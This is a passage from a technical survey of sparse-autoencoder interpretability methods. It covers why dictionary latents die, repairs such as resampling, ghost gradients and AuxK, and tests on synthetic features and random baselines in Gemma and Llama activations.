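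The exceptions were weights on neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. The autoencoder subtracted its offset $b$ before encoding, so each of these neurons gave it a nearly constant, non-zero input. A weight with the opposite sign to that input lowers the latent's pre-activation on every token. This is another constant shift, but this one is created by training. Anthropic presented the idea in an informal note, with some checks on larger models.

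The optimizer can cause further deaths. Adam, the usual choice, divides a running average of each gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. While a latent is inactive and its gradients are zero, both averages shrink, and the update when it next fires can be too large. At the decay rates Wang and colleagues used, 0.9 and 0.999, the first gradient after a long pause moves a weight about 3.2 times as far as a steady gradient would. They write that an oversized update can switch the latent off again, but they also write that momentum "continues to accumulate" during inactivity, which is incorrect when the gradients are zero. SparseAdam avoids the oversized update by leaving both averages unchanged while a latent is inactive. Together with Active Subspace Initialization, it reduced the share of dead latents from 87 to under 1 per cent in a dictionary of a million latents.

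### Which causes carry over from codebooks

As in a codebook, only the winning latents in a sparse autoencoder are updated. However, dozens of latents can win on each token, which gives each one more chances, and in the Llama results fewer latents die as the number of winners per token rises.

Codebooks and sparse autoencoders can also both suffer from a mismatch between entries and data. When the inputs lie far from the origin and code vectors of equal length surround it, only the few that point toward the inputs are ever selected, much as in a TopK autoencoder when $\gamma$ is large. Mean-centring corrects this mismatch, as Fang and colleagues did by moving their disk of code vectors onto the disk of inputs. Death by ReLU has no equivalent in a codebook, because a quantizer always selects some code vector, however far it is from the input.

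Encoder drift can cause codebook collapse. In *NSVQ*, Lu and colleagues varied only the encoder's learning rate, from a tenth to ten times its normal value. With no safeguards, higher rates made the encoder's outputs drift more, and the codebook collapsed. When they made extra updates to nearby code vectors and replaced idle ones, utilization hardly changed across the same range of rates. In another run, they pretrained the encoder and initialized the codebook with k-means, but utilization still fell once training resumed with the quantizer.

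Drift in the model's activations does not kill latents in a dictionary trained on a frozen model, though it could if the model were still learning. The dictionary's own latents and offset still change during training, and these changes can also kill latents, as happens when some fall below zero while others revive.

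## Experiments on reviving dead latents, and which codebook repairs transfer

Reconstruction error does not train dead latents, so researchers have tried moving them to new positions and giving them a separate loss. They have also changed how training starts so that fewer latents die, which has made the other repairs less necessary on language models.

### Neuron resampling

Bricken and colleagues trained each autoencoder for a million steps, with 8,192 activation vectors per step. After 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 steps, they repaired the dead latents as follows:

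1. Find every latent that has not fired in the last 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activation vectors.
2. Compute the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. For each dead latent, draw one of these inputs with probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. Scale the input to length one and make it the latent's dictionary direction.
5. Point the latent's encoder weights the same way, with a fifth of the average length among live latents, and set its encoder offset to zero.
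6. Reset the Adam optimizer's running averages for every parameter that changed.

The short encoder weights make the new latent fire weakly at first, so it disturbs the others less. The recipe lowered the loss and produced more latents of the kind that was usually interpretable, compared with either no resampling or giving dead latents new random weights. Bricken and colleagues give no figures for these comparisons and call some of the evidence for their training choices anecdotal. The recipe also caused sudden jumps in the loss, and resampling too often made training diverge.

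The draw in step 3 resembles k-means++, which also favours badly represented points, but it favours them more strongly. If the loss is mostly squared reconstruction error, the two rules are

$$P_{\text{k-means++}}(x)\propto\|x-c_{q(x)}\|^2,\qquad P_{\text{resampling}}(x)\propto\|x-\hat x\|^4 .$$

In the six-point example with an idle centre at 40, the k-means++ weights would move that centre to 0 or 1, where it would not help, about 0.5 per cent of the time. Fourth-power weights would do so about 0.005 per cent of the time. But they can also place many of the new latents on a few corrupted inputs with very large errors.

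A more important difference is that k-means++ recalculates the distances after each pick, so a group of points is less likely to be picked again once it has a centre. Resampling draws all the new positions from the same list of losses. If 1,000 latents are dead and one badly represented group of inputs has 5 per cent of the total weight, resampling places about 50 latents in that group. When the average encoder length is 1 and the offset $b$ is small, each of them adds about a fifth of the input to the reconstruction. Together they add about ten times the input, which might explain the jumps in the loss. They also remain near-duplicates unless later training separates them.

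Reports differ on how well resampling works. In January 2024, Anthropic wrote that more than half the latents in very large autoencoders can be dead even with resampling. Gao and colleagues trained ordinary ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 for comparison, resampling four times, and these generally had no more dead latents than their TopK autoencoders. Dictionary size may explain much of the disagreement, since Anthropic also found that larger dictionaries have a larger share of dead latents.

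### Ghost gradients

In the same note, Anthropic introduced ghost gradients, which leave a dead latent where it is and train it on the reconstruction error $e=x-\hat x$. A second pass through the autoencoder uses only the set $D$ of latents that have not fired for two million tokens. It replaces ReLU with an exponential function of each latent's pre-activation $u_j$:

$$g=s\sum_{j\in D}e^{u_j}d_j,\qquad\text{with } s \text{ chosen so that } \|g\|=\tfrac12\|e\| .$$

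The extra loss is $\|e-g\|^2$, rescaled to the size of the ordinary reconstruction error. Training treats $s$ as a constant. The exponential has a positive slope everywhere, so a latent gets a gradient even if its pre-activation is negative on every token.

Anthropic made $g$ shorter than $e$ so that the loss would tend to raise the pre-activations. Whether it does so depends on the latent's direction. Suppose there is only one dead latent, and its direction has cosine $c$ with the error. A gradient step then changes $u$ in proportion to

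$$\|e\|^2\left(c-\tfrac12\right).$$

The pre-activation rises only if $c$ is above one half, but a random direction in hundreds of dimensions has a cosine near zero. The loss therefore lowers the pre-activation at first. It also turns the latent's direction toward the error, so the pre-activation can rise later. When thousands of dead latents point in random directions, each contributes little to $g$ and the required cosine is close to zero, so the loss raises the pre-activations of about half of them from the start.

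Ghost gradients left very few dead latents, often none. Autoencoders trained with them performed at least as well as those trained with resampling when both had the same number of live latents. The method roughly doubles the computation, but Anthropic argued that this often took less computation than training a large dictionary in which half the latents would die. Anthropic later changed its mind and had stopped using the method by April 2024.

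### AuxK and matching directions at the start

AuxK, from Gao and colleagues, is a simpler version of the same idea. It flags latents that have not fired for about 10 million tokens and selects those with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them. Their combined output $\hat e$ has to rebuild what the live latents missed:

$$L=\|x-\hat x\|^2+\alpha\,\|e-\hat e\|^2,\qquad \alpha\approx\tfrac1{32}.$$

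AuxK adds about 10 per cent to the computation, because its loss shares one encoder pass with the main loss. Unlike ghost gradients, it gives no gradient to a latent whose pre-activation is always negative.

Gao and colleagues also initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so each latent's encoder weights start out pointing in its dictionary direction. The two can then move apart during training, whereas a vector quantizer always uses the same vector to select a code and to represent it in the output.

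A short calculation suggests why the match helps. If a latent adds a small amount $a$ of its direction $d_j$ to the reconstruction, the squared error changes by

$$-2a\,(e\cdot d_j)+a^2 .$$

Early in training, the error still resembles the input. A latent whose encoder and decoder directions match fires when the input has a positive component along $d_j$, so its output tends to reduce the error. If the directions are unrelated, the output increases the error about half the time, and training then pushes the latent's activation down. This fits Anthropic's suggestion that latents die if they never learn a useful decoder direction.

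Gao and colleagues tested both measures on GPT-2 with a dictionary of two million latents, 32 of them active at a time. With neither measure, up to 90 per cent of latents died. With either or both, the number of dead latents rose early in training and then generally fell. They attribute most of the reduction to using the two together. Their largest dictionary, trained on GPT-4 with both measures, still had about 1.1 million dead latents out of 16 million. The transposed start also substantially lowered the reconstruction error in a smaller dictionary.

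These runs also had the advantage of starting the offset $b$ at the geometric median of the activations, which removes most of the constant shift described in the previous section. The results therefore do not conflict with the later finding that AuxK cannot revive latents killed by a large shift.

### Training without a revival step

By April 2024, Anthropic had dropped both resampling and ghost gradients because less than 1 per cent of its latents were dead at the end of training. Its new recipe initialises the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. The sparsity penalty begins at zero and reaches full strength after 5 per cent of training, and the learning rate falls to zero over the last 20 per cent. The decoder directions no longer need unit length, and the sparsity penalty accounts for their length.

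Anthropic did not test each change separately, so the low death rate can't be attributed to the transposed start alone. Lowering the learning rate may also have helped, since Gao and colleagues saw fewer dead latents when they lowered it late in training. Adding resampling or ghost gradients to the new recipe did not reduce the loss, but there were few dead latents left to revive.

The recipe worked for dictionaries of up to several million latents in language models of various sizes, but it may work less well elsewhere. The new encoder no longer subtracts an offset before applying its weights, and both offsets start at zero, so nothing removes a large constant shift when training begins. In the protein model layers where Simon and colleagues found such shifts, many latents would probably be dead before the first training step.

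Dictionary size could also be a problem. Anthropic noted that reconstruction error at the start of training grows with dictionary size, and it published further optimization techniques in January 2025. Gao and colleagues mention another Anthropic dictionary in which only 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive.

### More live latents without better results

In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) tested AuxK outside language-model interpretability, in a medical search system. They trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings from a Gemini model, which are vectors that summarize whole texts. They added a loss to make the codes for a question and its relevant documents similar, then ranked documents by how similar their codes were to the question's. The table gives averages over three runs for dictionaries of 9,216 latents. A latent counts as dead if it fires on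 none of the training documents or questions.

| Active latents | Dead without AuxK | Dead with AuxK |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,713 (29.4%) | 38 (0.4%) |
| 128 | 1,296 (14.1%) | 184 (2.0%) |

The autoencoders started with matching encoder and decoder directions and had an offset at the geometric median, but some latents still died. AuxK revived most of these, but search did not improve. Results were about the same on the document collection used for training. On five other collections, results were worse in three of ten comparisons and showed no clear change in the other seven. The largest drop was on a collection of medical science questions, from 39.6 to 33.1 on a 100-point measure of how near the top relevant documents were ranked.

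One possible reason is that the revived latents effectively enlarged the dictionary. Bouchacourt and Brison found that, with sparse codes, their smallest dictionaries usually matched or beat larger ones on unfamiliar collections. The revived latents may have learned details specific to the training documents. These latents may still be useful for interpretation, which the search scores do not measure.

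Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, compared designs that also differ greatly in how many latents die. Their own design lets a latent have a positive or negative strength, so one direction can represent two opposite features. The latent stays at zero while its signal lies between two learned thresholds. AbsTopK also allows both signs, but keeps a fixed number of the values largest in magnitude. The gated autoencoder allows only positive strengths. The dictionaries in the next table have 32,768 latents, about 64 of them active at a time, and were trained on one layer of the language model Pythia-1B. All runs resampled dead latents every 12,500 steps.

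| Design | Dead latents | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | 73.7% | 0.711 |
| AbsTopK | 0.0% | 0.666 |
| Sign-aware | 0.8% | 0.741 |
| Sign-aware, thresholds also reset | 0.8% | 0.741 |
| Sign-aware, thresholds start near zero | 26.9% | 0.715 |

The gated autoencoder reads each latent through its own dictionary direction throughout training, but this match and frequent resampling did not keep most of its latents alive. The training conditions may be partly responsible. Bricken and colleagues found that small batches and repeated data increase the number of dead latents, and these runs used batches of only 256 activation vectors and went through the data about twice.

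AbsTopK had no dead latents but explained less of the variance than the gated autoencoder, in which almost three quarters were dead. The comparison shows that a design with more live latents can reconstruct worse, but it does not isolate the effect of dead latents, because AbsTopK also has a separate encoder.

The fourth row shows the effect of resetting a latent's thresholds when it is resampled. In the sign-aware design, a resampled latent normally keeps the thresholds it had when it died. Resetting them made no difference on this layer, but it seems to have mattered on a layer of SmolLM3-3B, another language model. Without resets, reconstruction broke down in 17 of 24 full-size runs there, usually within a few steps of when the thresholds began to train. Twelve further runs without resets all failed. None of the 48 full-length runs with resets failed.

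Unlike the failed runs, the 48 successful runs used half-size dictionaries and thresholds that started near zero. Many trials with smaller dictionaries but no threshold resets also failed, so size alone does not explain the difference. Sixteen shorter runs with full-size dictionaries and resets did not break down, although four got noticeably worse during training. Wieciech and colleagues recommend resetting the thresholds by default. Bricken and colleagues had similarly reset the offset and the optimizer's averages, so that a latent with a new direction would not keep settings from its old one.

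### Which codebook repairs carry over

Initializing entries from data suits a codebook, whose vectors describe whole inputs, better than a dictionary, whose latents should each describe one feature. If an activation consists of 16 equally strong, perpendicular features, its cosine with each is 0.25, below the 0.8 that Korznikov and colleagues require for a match. A latent initialized to that activation has to lose 15 of the features during training. Neuron resampling has the same weakness because it copies the whole input. AuxK and ghost gradients instead train dead latents on the reconstruction error, which excludes much of what the live latents already represent.

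*Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly* compares starting dictionary directions taken from raw data with perpendicular ones. The perpendicular directions always led to faster learning once the average cosine between each known feature and its closest dictionary direction had passed 0.95. The suggested reason is that the data sample misses rare features or hides them behind common ones. For example, if a feature appears on one token in a million, a random sample of 32,768 activations has about a 97 per cent chance of containing no example of it.

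The results for mean-centring and Active Subspace Initialization in the previous section show that using overall statistics of the data works better on suitable layers.

The commitment loss has nothing to act on when the model is frozen. Its counterpart for a dictionary would be

$$\beta\,\|x-\mathrm{sg}[\hat x]\|^2 .$$

The activation $x$ is fixed and the stop-gradient operator blocks gradients through $\hat x$, so the derivative with respect to every trained parameter is zero.

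The situation changes if the model trains together with its codebook. In *Codebook Features* (2023), Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman fine-tuned neural networks, including language models, with codebooks inside their layers. Each activation became the sum of a few code vectors. In such a model, a commitment loss would have a gradient of $2\beta(x-\hat x)$ with respect to the activation $x$, so training would pull $x$ toward its reconstruction $\hat x$. If an activation contained two features and the codebook had an entry for only one, the loss would weaken the other feature in the model. Coverage could then rise without any improvement in the codebook, because the model had lost a feature. The codebook would also describe the retrained model, which may differ from the original. Joint training also brings back encoder drift, so the codebook repairs designed for drift become relevant again.

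Giving a gradient to entries that were not selected transfers well from codebooks to interpretability dictionaries, as ghost gradients and AuxK show. The codebook versions usually pull unused vectors toward whole inputs, whereas a dead latent can learn just the part of an activation that the other latents fail to reconstruct.

Shared parameters carry over only in part. An autoencoder trained on whitened activations learns directions $r_j$, which correspond to

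$$d_j=\Sigma^{1/2}r_j$$

in the original space. All latents thus share one linear map, and each $r_j$ can still move on its own. Whitening fixes the map before training, whereas SimVQ learns the map and freezes the individual vectors. This would be a poor choice for a dictionary. With 32,768 latents in 768 dimensions, the learned matrix can move 768 independent vectors to any chosen directions, but this determines the other 32,000. Every latent might stay in use, yet few could match a particular feature.

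Fixed grids such as FSQ are even less suitable, because a frozen model's activations cannot adapt to the grid. A grid also divides the space along the original coordinates. In a language model, these coordinates are the neurons, which dictionaries are meant to improve on.

| Codebook repair | Counterpart in a sparse autoencoder | Does it carry over? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization from single inputs | Directions copied from activations | Poorly: slower in the late stage of training | Tested |
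| Initialization from overall statistics | Mean-centring, Active Subspace Initialization | Yes, on layers with the matching problem | Tested |
| Resampling | Neuron resampling | Partly: many latents can still die | Tested |
| Commitment loss | None while the model is frozen | No, unless the model also trains | Argued from the zero gradient |
| Gradients to losing entries | Ghost gradients, AuxK | Yes, but AuxK needs positive pre-activations | Tested |
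| Shared reparameterization, free vectors | Whitening | Yes, when a few directions hold most of the variance | Tested |
| Shared reparameterization, frozen vectors | Frozen random directions with one learned matrix | Probably not, if the aim is coverage | Argued by analogy |
| Fixed codebook | Fixed grid over the activations | No | Argued by analogy |

### What revived latents become

A revived latent may fire so rarely that it is hardly more useful than a dead one. Bricken and colleagues plotted how often their latents fired and found two clusters in many dictionaries. In one example, the more active cluster centred on about one token in 100,000 and the other on about one in 10 million. Almost all latents in the more active cluster had a clear meaning, while almost none in the other did. Longer training killed more of the rare latents, which suggests that many were already dying. Bricken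 and colleagues therefore judged resampling by how many latents it added to the more active cluster, which is a better measure than the number of dead latents.

Gao and colleagues found only one cluster in their dictionaries, but their sample was too small to show whether there were others. In 15 million tokens, a latent that fires on one token in 10 million would fire 1.5 times on average, and 22 per cent of the time it would not fire at all. AuxK stops training a latent once it has fired within the last 10 million tokens, so a latent can fire just often enough to count as live, however little it contributes.

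Other revived latents may duplicate existing ones. Anthropic reported that large dictionaries trained with its original recipe, which included resampling, often had many dead latents or many nearly identical ones. It did not say whether resampling produced the duplicates, but drawing many new directions from the same badly represented inputs could do so. Duplicates raise utilization just as distinct latents do, so detecting them requires comparing the directions or checking which latents fire together.

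Another problem with sign-aware latents is that one latent can be active for two unrelated reasons. Wieciech and colleagues had two language models examine 150 latents that fired with both signs. The models agreed on 135 of them and judged the two sides to have opposite meanings in only two. In 64 per cent, the sides were unrelated, about the same share as for randomly paired latents. Such a latent counts as live if either side fires, but its activity has a clear meaning only if its sign is also considered.

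In the previous section, centring (on ESM3) and Active Subspace Initialization (on Llama) produced gains by preventing latents from dying at the start, so those gains do not show what happens to latents revived later.

Researchers could mark each latent when resampling or AuxK revives it, then compare it at the end of training with latents that never died. The comparison could cover how often each latent fires, how close it is to its nearest neighbour, and how much the reconstruction error rises without it. On artificial data, researchers could also check whether each revived latent matches a feature that no other latent had captured.

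## Tests on synthetic data and against random baselines

Researchers can count a dictionary's matches to the true features only on synthetic data, where those features are known. On a real model, they can instead compare a trained dictionary with one whose latents are partly random. If the two score about the same, the score is no evidence that training found the model's features.

### Good reconstruction with low coverage

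Korznikov and colleagues assigned random directions to 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was a sum of about 20 features. The dictionaries had 3,200 latents with about 20 active at a time, so both numbers matched the data. Earlier synthetic tests typically had about two features per dimension instead of 32, which makes recovery easier.

The tests compared TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders with BatchTopK autoencoders and Matryoshka dictionaries. BatchTopK applies TopK's limit on active latents to a whole batch, so the number can vary between inputs. Matryoshka dictionaries consist of nested groups of latents, and each group has to reconstruct the input by itself.

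In the first test, every feature was active on one input in 160. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features, counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match. The other three methods explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK matched 3 of the 3,200 features.

In the second test, feature frequencies ranged from one input in 16 to one in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them frequent ones. The Matryoshka dictionary found a few more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common.

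A dictionary can miss many features and still reconstruct well because some features are much more frequent than others. The most frequent 43 per cent of features account for nearly 99 per cent of all feature activity. If those are the ones TopK found, the 57 per cent it missed hardly affect reconstruction. The most frequent 8 per cent account for only about 55 per cent of the activity, so the other three designs must have got part of their 71 per cent from combinations of latents that stand in for features they do not match.

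Frequency cannot be the whole explanation, because three designs also failed when all features were equally common. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit allows fewer alternative solutions, but they did not test this.

### What a latent for a rare feature saves

Suppose a feature is active on a fraction $p$ of inputs, always with strength $a$, and its direction is perpendicular to everything else in the dictionary. Without a latent for it, the squared error on those inputs is larger by $a^2$. A perfect latent therefore lowers the average loss by

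$$p\,a^2 .$$

With $a=1$, a latent for the most common feature in the second test saves 0.063, about 20,000 times as much as the 0.0000032 that a latent for the rarest feature saves. If the latent for the common feature leaves 1 per cent of that feature's squared error, a second latent that removes this remainder saves 0.00063, which is still 200 times as much as a perfect latent for the rarest feature.

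The sparsity penalty does not create this preference. If activity adds a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of strength, the loss is lowest when the latent's strength is $a-\lambda/2$, which saves $p\,(a-\lambda/2)^2$. The frequency $p$ again only scales the saving, so a latent for a rare feature still lowers the loss as long as $a>\lambda/2$.

False alarms matter more. If the latent also fires by mistake on a fraction $q$ of inputs, each time adding an unwanted strength $b$, the saving without a penalty is

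$$p\,a^2-q\,b^2 .$$

For the rarest feature, one full-strength false alarm in 316,000 inputs cancels the benefit. Overlapping features make false alarms likely, because a common feature also partly activates its neighbours' latents. The next section covers a related frequency threshold that Anthropic's researchers found in their language model Claude 3 Sonnet.

### A benchmark with 16,384 features

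*SynthSAEBench* uses data that should resemble a language model's activations more closely. The data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Base frequencies range from 40 per cent of inputs to 0.05 per cent. Two thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a feature such as "dog" can be active only when its parent, "animal", is active. Two children of the same parent are never active together. The features also have weak random correlations.

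The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for real language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features. At most a quarter of the 16,384 features can therefore have their own latent. The benchmark's main recovery score pairs each latent with a different feature, choosing the pairs that maximize cosine similarity, then averages over the 4,096 pairs. This measures how closely the latents match features rather than how many features they cover, so a dictionary could get a perfect score while missing 12,288 features.

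Dictionaries often had clean latents or good reconstruction, but not both. Matryoshka dictionaries had the best recovery scores and an average F1 score of up to 0.88, but reconstructed poorly. Matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed best, but its latents matched the features poorly. When the same number of features were packed into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit explained more of the variance, but its latents matched the features even less well.

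The activations contained enough information to do better. Linear classifiers trained on the correct labels reached an average F1 score of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features.

BatchTopK and especially Matryoshka dictionaries had more dead latents with only 15 active latents per input than at less sparse settings, despite AuxK. In a Matryoshka dictionary, AuxK normally trains all dead latents on the error that the full dictionary leaves. A dead latent in the first group of 128 should instead help reduce the much larger error that that group alone leaves. Giving each group its own auxiliary loss reduced the number of dead latents but did not eliminate them, whereas matching pursuit never produced any.

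Many of these latents still fired occasionally, but too rarely to count as live. In a real model, such a latent might represent a very rare feature. Here the rarest feature should be active about 500 times in the million samples of the dead-latent test, so a latent that never fires during the test cannot be a working detector for any feature. *SynthSAEBench* suggests that training had settled into a poor local minimum.

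### Equal learning rates for rare features

Frequency also affects how fast a latent learns. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, consider a latent that already responds to its feature but does not yet point in quite the right direction. Only inputs that contain the feature correct the direction, so the average gradient is proportional to $p$. After training time $t$ with learning rate $\eta$, the remaining error is

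$$e^{-\eta p t}$$

times its initial size. At the frequencies in the test by Korznikov and colleagues, the rarest feature would take 20,000 times as long as the most common to halve its error. Adam partly compensates by rescaling each gradient. Under simplifying assumptions, Vafaii and colleagues prove that the slowest direction still takes at least the square root of the frequency ratio times as long as the fastest, or about 140 times as long here.

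They propose to cancel the effect with the natural gradient, which measures the size of an update by how much it changes the model's predictions. Write $D$ for the matrix of dictionary directions, $D^*$ for its best value given the current activations, and $E$ for the matrix of average products of latent activities, whose diagonal holds the frequencies. Ordinary gradient descent and the natural gradient then change $D$ at the rates

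$$-\eta\,(D-D^*)\,E\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\eta\,(D-D^*)\,E\,E_p^{-1},$$

where $E_p$ holds the activity that the model expects before it sees the input. If these expectations are correct, $E$ and $E_p^{-1}$ cancel and every direction improves at the same rate.

The proof holds the activations fixed, so it does not explain how a latent comes to respond to a rare feature. It also assumes that every latent is sometimes active, so it does not cover dead latents.

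Their method, BeFOND, has no encoder. It finds each input's active latents through repeated updates in which latents with overlapping directions suppress one another. This should reduce false alarms, so the results reflect better inference as well as the natural gradient.

They tested it on a wider version of *SynthSAEBench* with as many latents as features (16,384 of each), so complete coverage was possible. The table gives the recovery score and the average F1 score for the rarest quarter of the features. Rows with a plus sign are single runs with modified training, and the others are averages over three runs. "Mean-field" also infers activations through repeated updates but trains its dictionary with Adam.

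| Method | Dead latents | Recovery score | F1, rarest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 8,092 | 0.483 | 0.187 |
| BatchTopK | 1,672 | 0.536 | 0.298 |
| Matryoshka | 5,159 | 0.583 | 0.405 |
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 149 | 0.651 | 0.524 |
| Mean-field | 570 | 0.784 | 0.726 |
| Matching pursuit | 2 | 0.813 | 0.824 |
| BatchTopK+ | 504 | 0.812 | 0.585 |
| Matryoshka+ | 495 | 0.841 | 0.846 |
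| JumpReLU+ | 367 | 0.861 | 0.729 |
| BeFOND | 0.3 | 0.898 | 0.952 |

BeFOND detected rare features best and had almost no dead latents, but the other rows show that the number of dead latents is only loosely related to rare-feature detection. BatchTopK had a third as many dead latents as Matryoshka but did worse on rare features. After the training changes, the two methods had nearly the same number of dead latents, but BatchTopK's F1 score for rare features was still 0.585, compared with 0.846 for Matryoshka.

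For the first 90 per cent of training, the modified BatchTopK lets every latent with a positive value somewhere in the batch fire at least once. The modified JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries resample dead latents. All three also lower the learning rate at the end of training and use different sparsity targets, so revival alone does not explain the improvement. The improvement was very large for JumpReLU, whose F1 score on rare features rose from 0.19 to 0.73.

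Matching pursuit did much better here than with 4,096 latents. Its poor matches in the smaller dictionary may have come from the shortage of latents, which favors latents that mix several features.

A feature that is active on one input in 2,000 counts as rare in this benchmark, but it still appears about 100,000 times in the 200 million training examples. These results do not show whether BeFOND would find a feature that occurs once in a million tokens.

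### A test in which no dictionary recovered all the features

The sparsity penalty also creates a problem when features form trees. Suppose "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular directions and both have strength 1. The penalty is $2\lambda$ with two separate latents, but only $\sqrt2\,\lambda$ with a single latent for the combined direction. It therefore favours a latent for "animal and dog" over one for "dog" alone.

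*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) tests when such merging replaces recovery. The experiment follows the specification of an open problem in Lionel Levine's research agenda on superposition. It uses 256 features in 64 dimensions. Each feature is active on one input in 32, unless it is the child in a nested pair. Plascencia varied the share of nested pairs, the strength of the penalty and the size of the dictionary. Ten combinations, with 20 random starts each, gave 200 dictionaries.

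Although reconstruction was nearly perfect, none of the dictionaries recovered all 256 features, and none contained a merged latent. The criterion for recovery was strict, since every feature needed its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Even at the best setting, an average of only 3.6 per cent of the features had a match. Across settings, the typical feature's closest latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.47 to 0.73.

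Reconstruction was so easy because so many latents were active. The data contained at most eight active features on average, while the dictionaries used between about 75 and 125 latents at once in a 64-dimensional space. With that many directions to combine, a dictionary can rebuild almost any input whether or not its latents match features. Some of these activations may have been negligible, because the count included every value above $10^{-8}$. Even so, the result provides little evidence about dictionaries that are about as sparse as the data, such as those of Korznikov and colleagues.

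Plascencia ruled out two other explanations. Doubling the training time at one setting raised the typical cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Training on small random batches instead of all the data at once gave a similar result at that setting, and it was fast enough to run on all 165 combinations in the specification. None of these 3,300 additional dictionaries recovered every feature, though a third of them had only 128 latents, too few to do so.

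The share of nested pairs made little difference, but its effect cannot be isolated because more nesting also means more rare features. A nested child is active on one input in 1,024 instead of one in 32. Recovery also failed when there was no nesting and all features were equally frequent. This agrees with the first test by Korznikov and colleagues, in which three designs failed although no feature was rare.

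### What artificial features leave out

All these tests assume that a feature is a direction and that activations are sums of such directions. A real model may represent some properties along a curve or surface, and then no single direction would be correct. *SynthSAEBench* includes trees and correlations, but their strength and the number of features are guesses, and real models may have kinds of structure that nobody has thought to simulate. When "dog" never occurs without "animal", the experimenter in a synthetic test decides whether the true unit is the separate "dog" direction or the combined one, but it is unclear which of these a real model uses.

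*SynthSAEBench* therefore describes itself as a lower bound, because a design that fails when the assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a real model. Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that their independent features make the task easier than it is in practice.

One weakness of this argument is that some synthetic tests are harder than a real model in another respect, the overlap between features. With random directions, a feature and its closest neighbour have a cosine similarity of between 0.35 and 0.4 in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues and by Plascencia, but about 0.15 in *SynthSAEBench*. *SynthSAEBench* estimates that a billion features would produce a value of 0.15 in a model the size of Google's Gemma-2-2B.

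The improvement in JumpReLU suggests that a failure may also come from the training recipe rather than the design. The ranking of designs changes with the recipe too. Matryoshka dictionaries matched the features best in the *SynthSAEBench* paper's own experiments, but worst when Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the benchmark with the hyperparameters from their own test.

### Random baselines on real activations

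Korznikov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with 73,728 and 131,072 latents. They compared ordinary dictionaries with three that were partly random:

- In a frozen decoder, the dictionary directions stay at their random starting values, and training changes only the encoder.
- In a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
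- In a frozen encoder, the encoder weights stay random, and training changes only the thresholds and the dictionary directions.

The table shows results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents, averaged over three runs. The probing test picks the single latent that best separates texts with and without some property, such as a language or a sentiment, and measures its accuracy. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing test changes latents to alter one fact in the model's output while preserving another, such as changing the country Paris is in to Japan while keeping French as the language Parisians speak. The score averages success at changing the first fact and success at preserving the second.

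| Dictionary | Gemma, layer 12: explained variance | Probing | Editing | Llama, layer 16: explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.533 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.519 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.491 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.492 |

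On Gemma, they also measured how interpretable the latents were. One language model described each latent from the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which of 100 texts would activate it. The predictions were right 90 per cent of the time for the fully trained dictionary and 88 per cent for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, predictions were still more than 70 per cent accurate for about 30 per cent of latents.

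Utilization did not distinguish the fully trained dictionary from those with a frozen component. About 0.5 per cent of latents were dead with a frozen decoder and 1 per cent with a frozen encoder, compared with 0.1 per cent after full training. A dictionary of random directions can therefore have almost no dead latents.

Korznikov and colleagues' significance tests weaken their conclusion that the baselines match trained dictionaries. Across layers and designs, the trained dictionary explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and it scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With three runs each, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the scores are equal.

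The editing scores should also be compared with about 0.5 rather than 0, because an edit that changes nothing fails completely at the first task and succeeds completely at the second. One failed JumpReLU baseline on Llama explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. The frozen dictionaries on Llama scored 0.49, no better than an edit that changes nothing, and even the trained dictionary hardly edited the model. On Gemma's layer 12, where editing worked, the frozen decoder's margin over 0.5 was about a quarter of the trained dictionary's.

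The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to full training, but its directions are only partly random. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value and still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that value. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02, so the latents can learn a great deal about the model's features. But they generally cannot meet the 0.8 standard for a match, because even the best-placed of the 73,728 latents could reach a cosine of only about 0.67 with a typical feature. The comparison therefore shows that a dictionary with almost no coverage by that standard can score nearly as well as a fully trained one.

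Probing has a simpler weakness, which is that it selects the best of tens of thousands of latents, and some of those will track a given property by chance. The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline because a latent's activity comes from the encoder, which still learns when the decoder is frozen. On Gemma's layer 12, the dictionary with a frozen encoder had more than 60 per cent of the trained dictionary's advantage over guessing.

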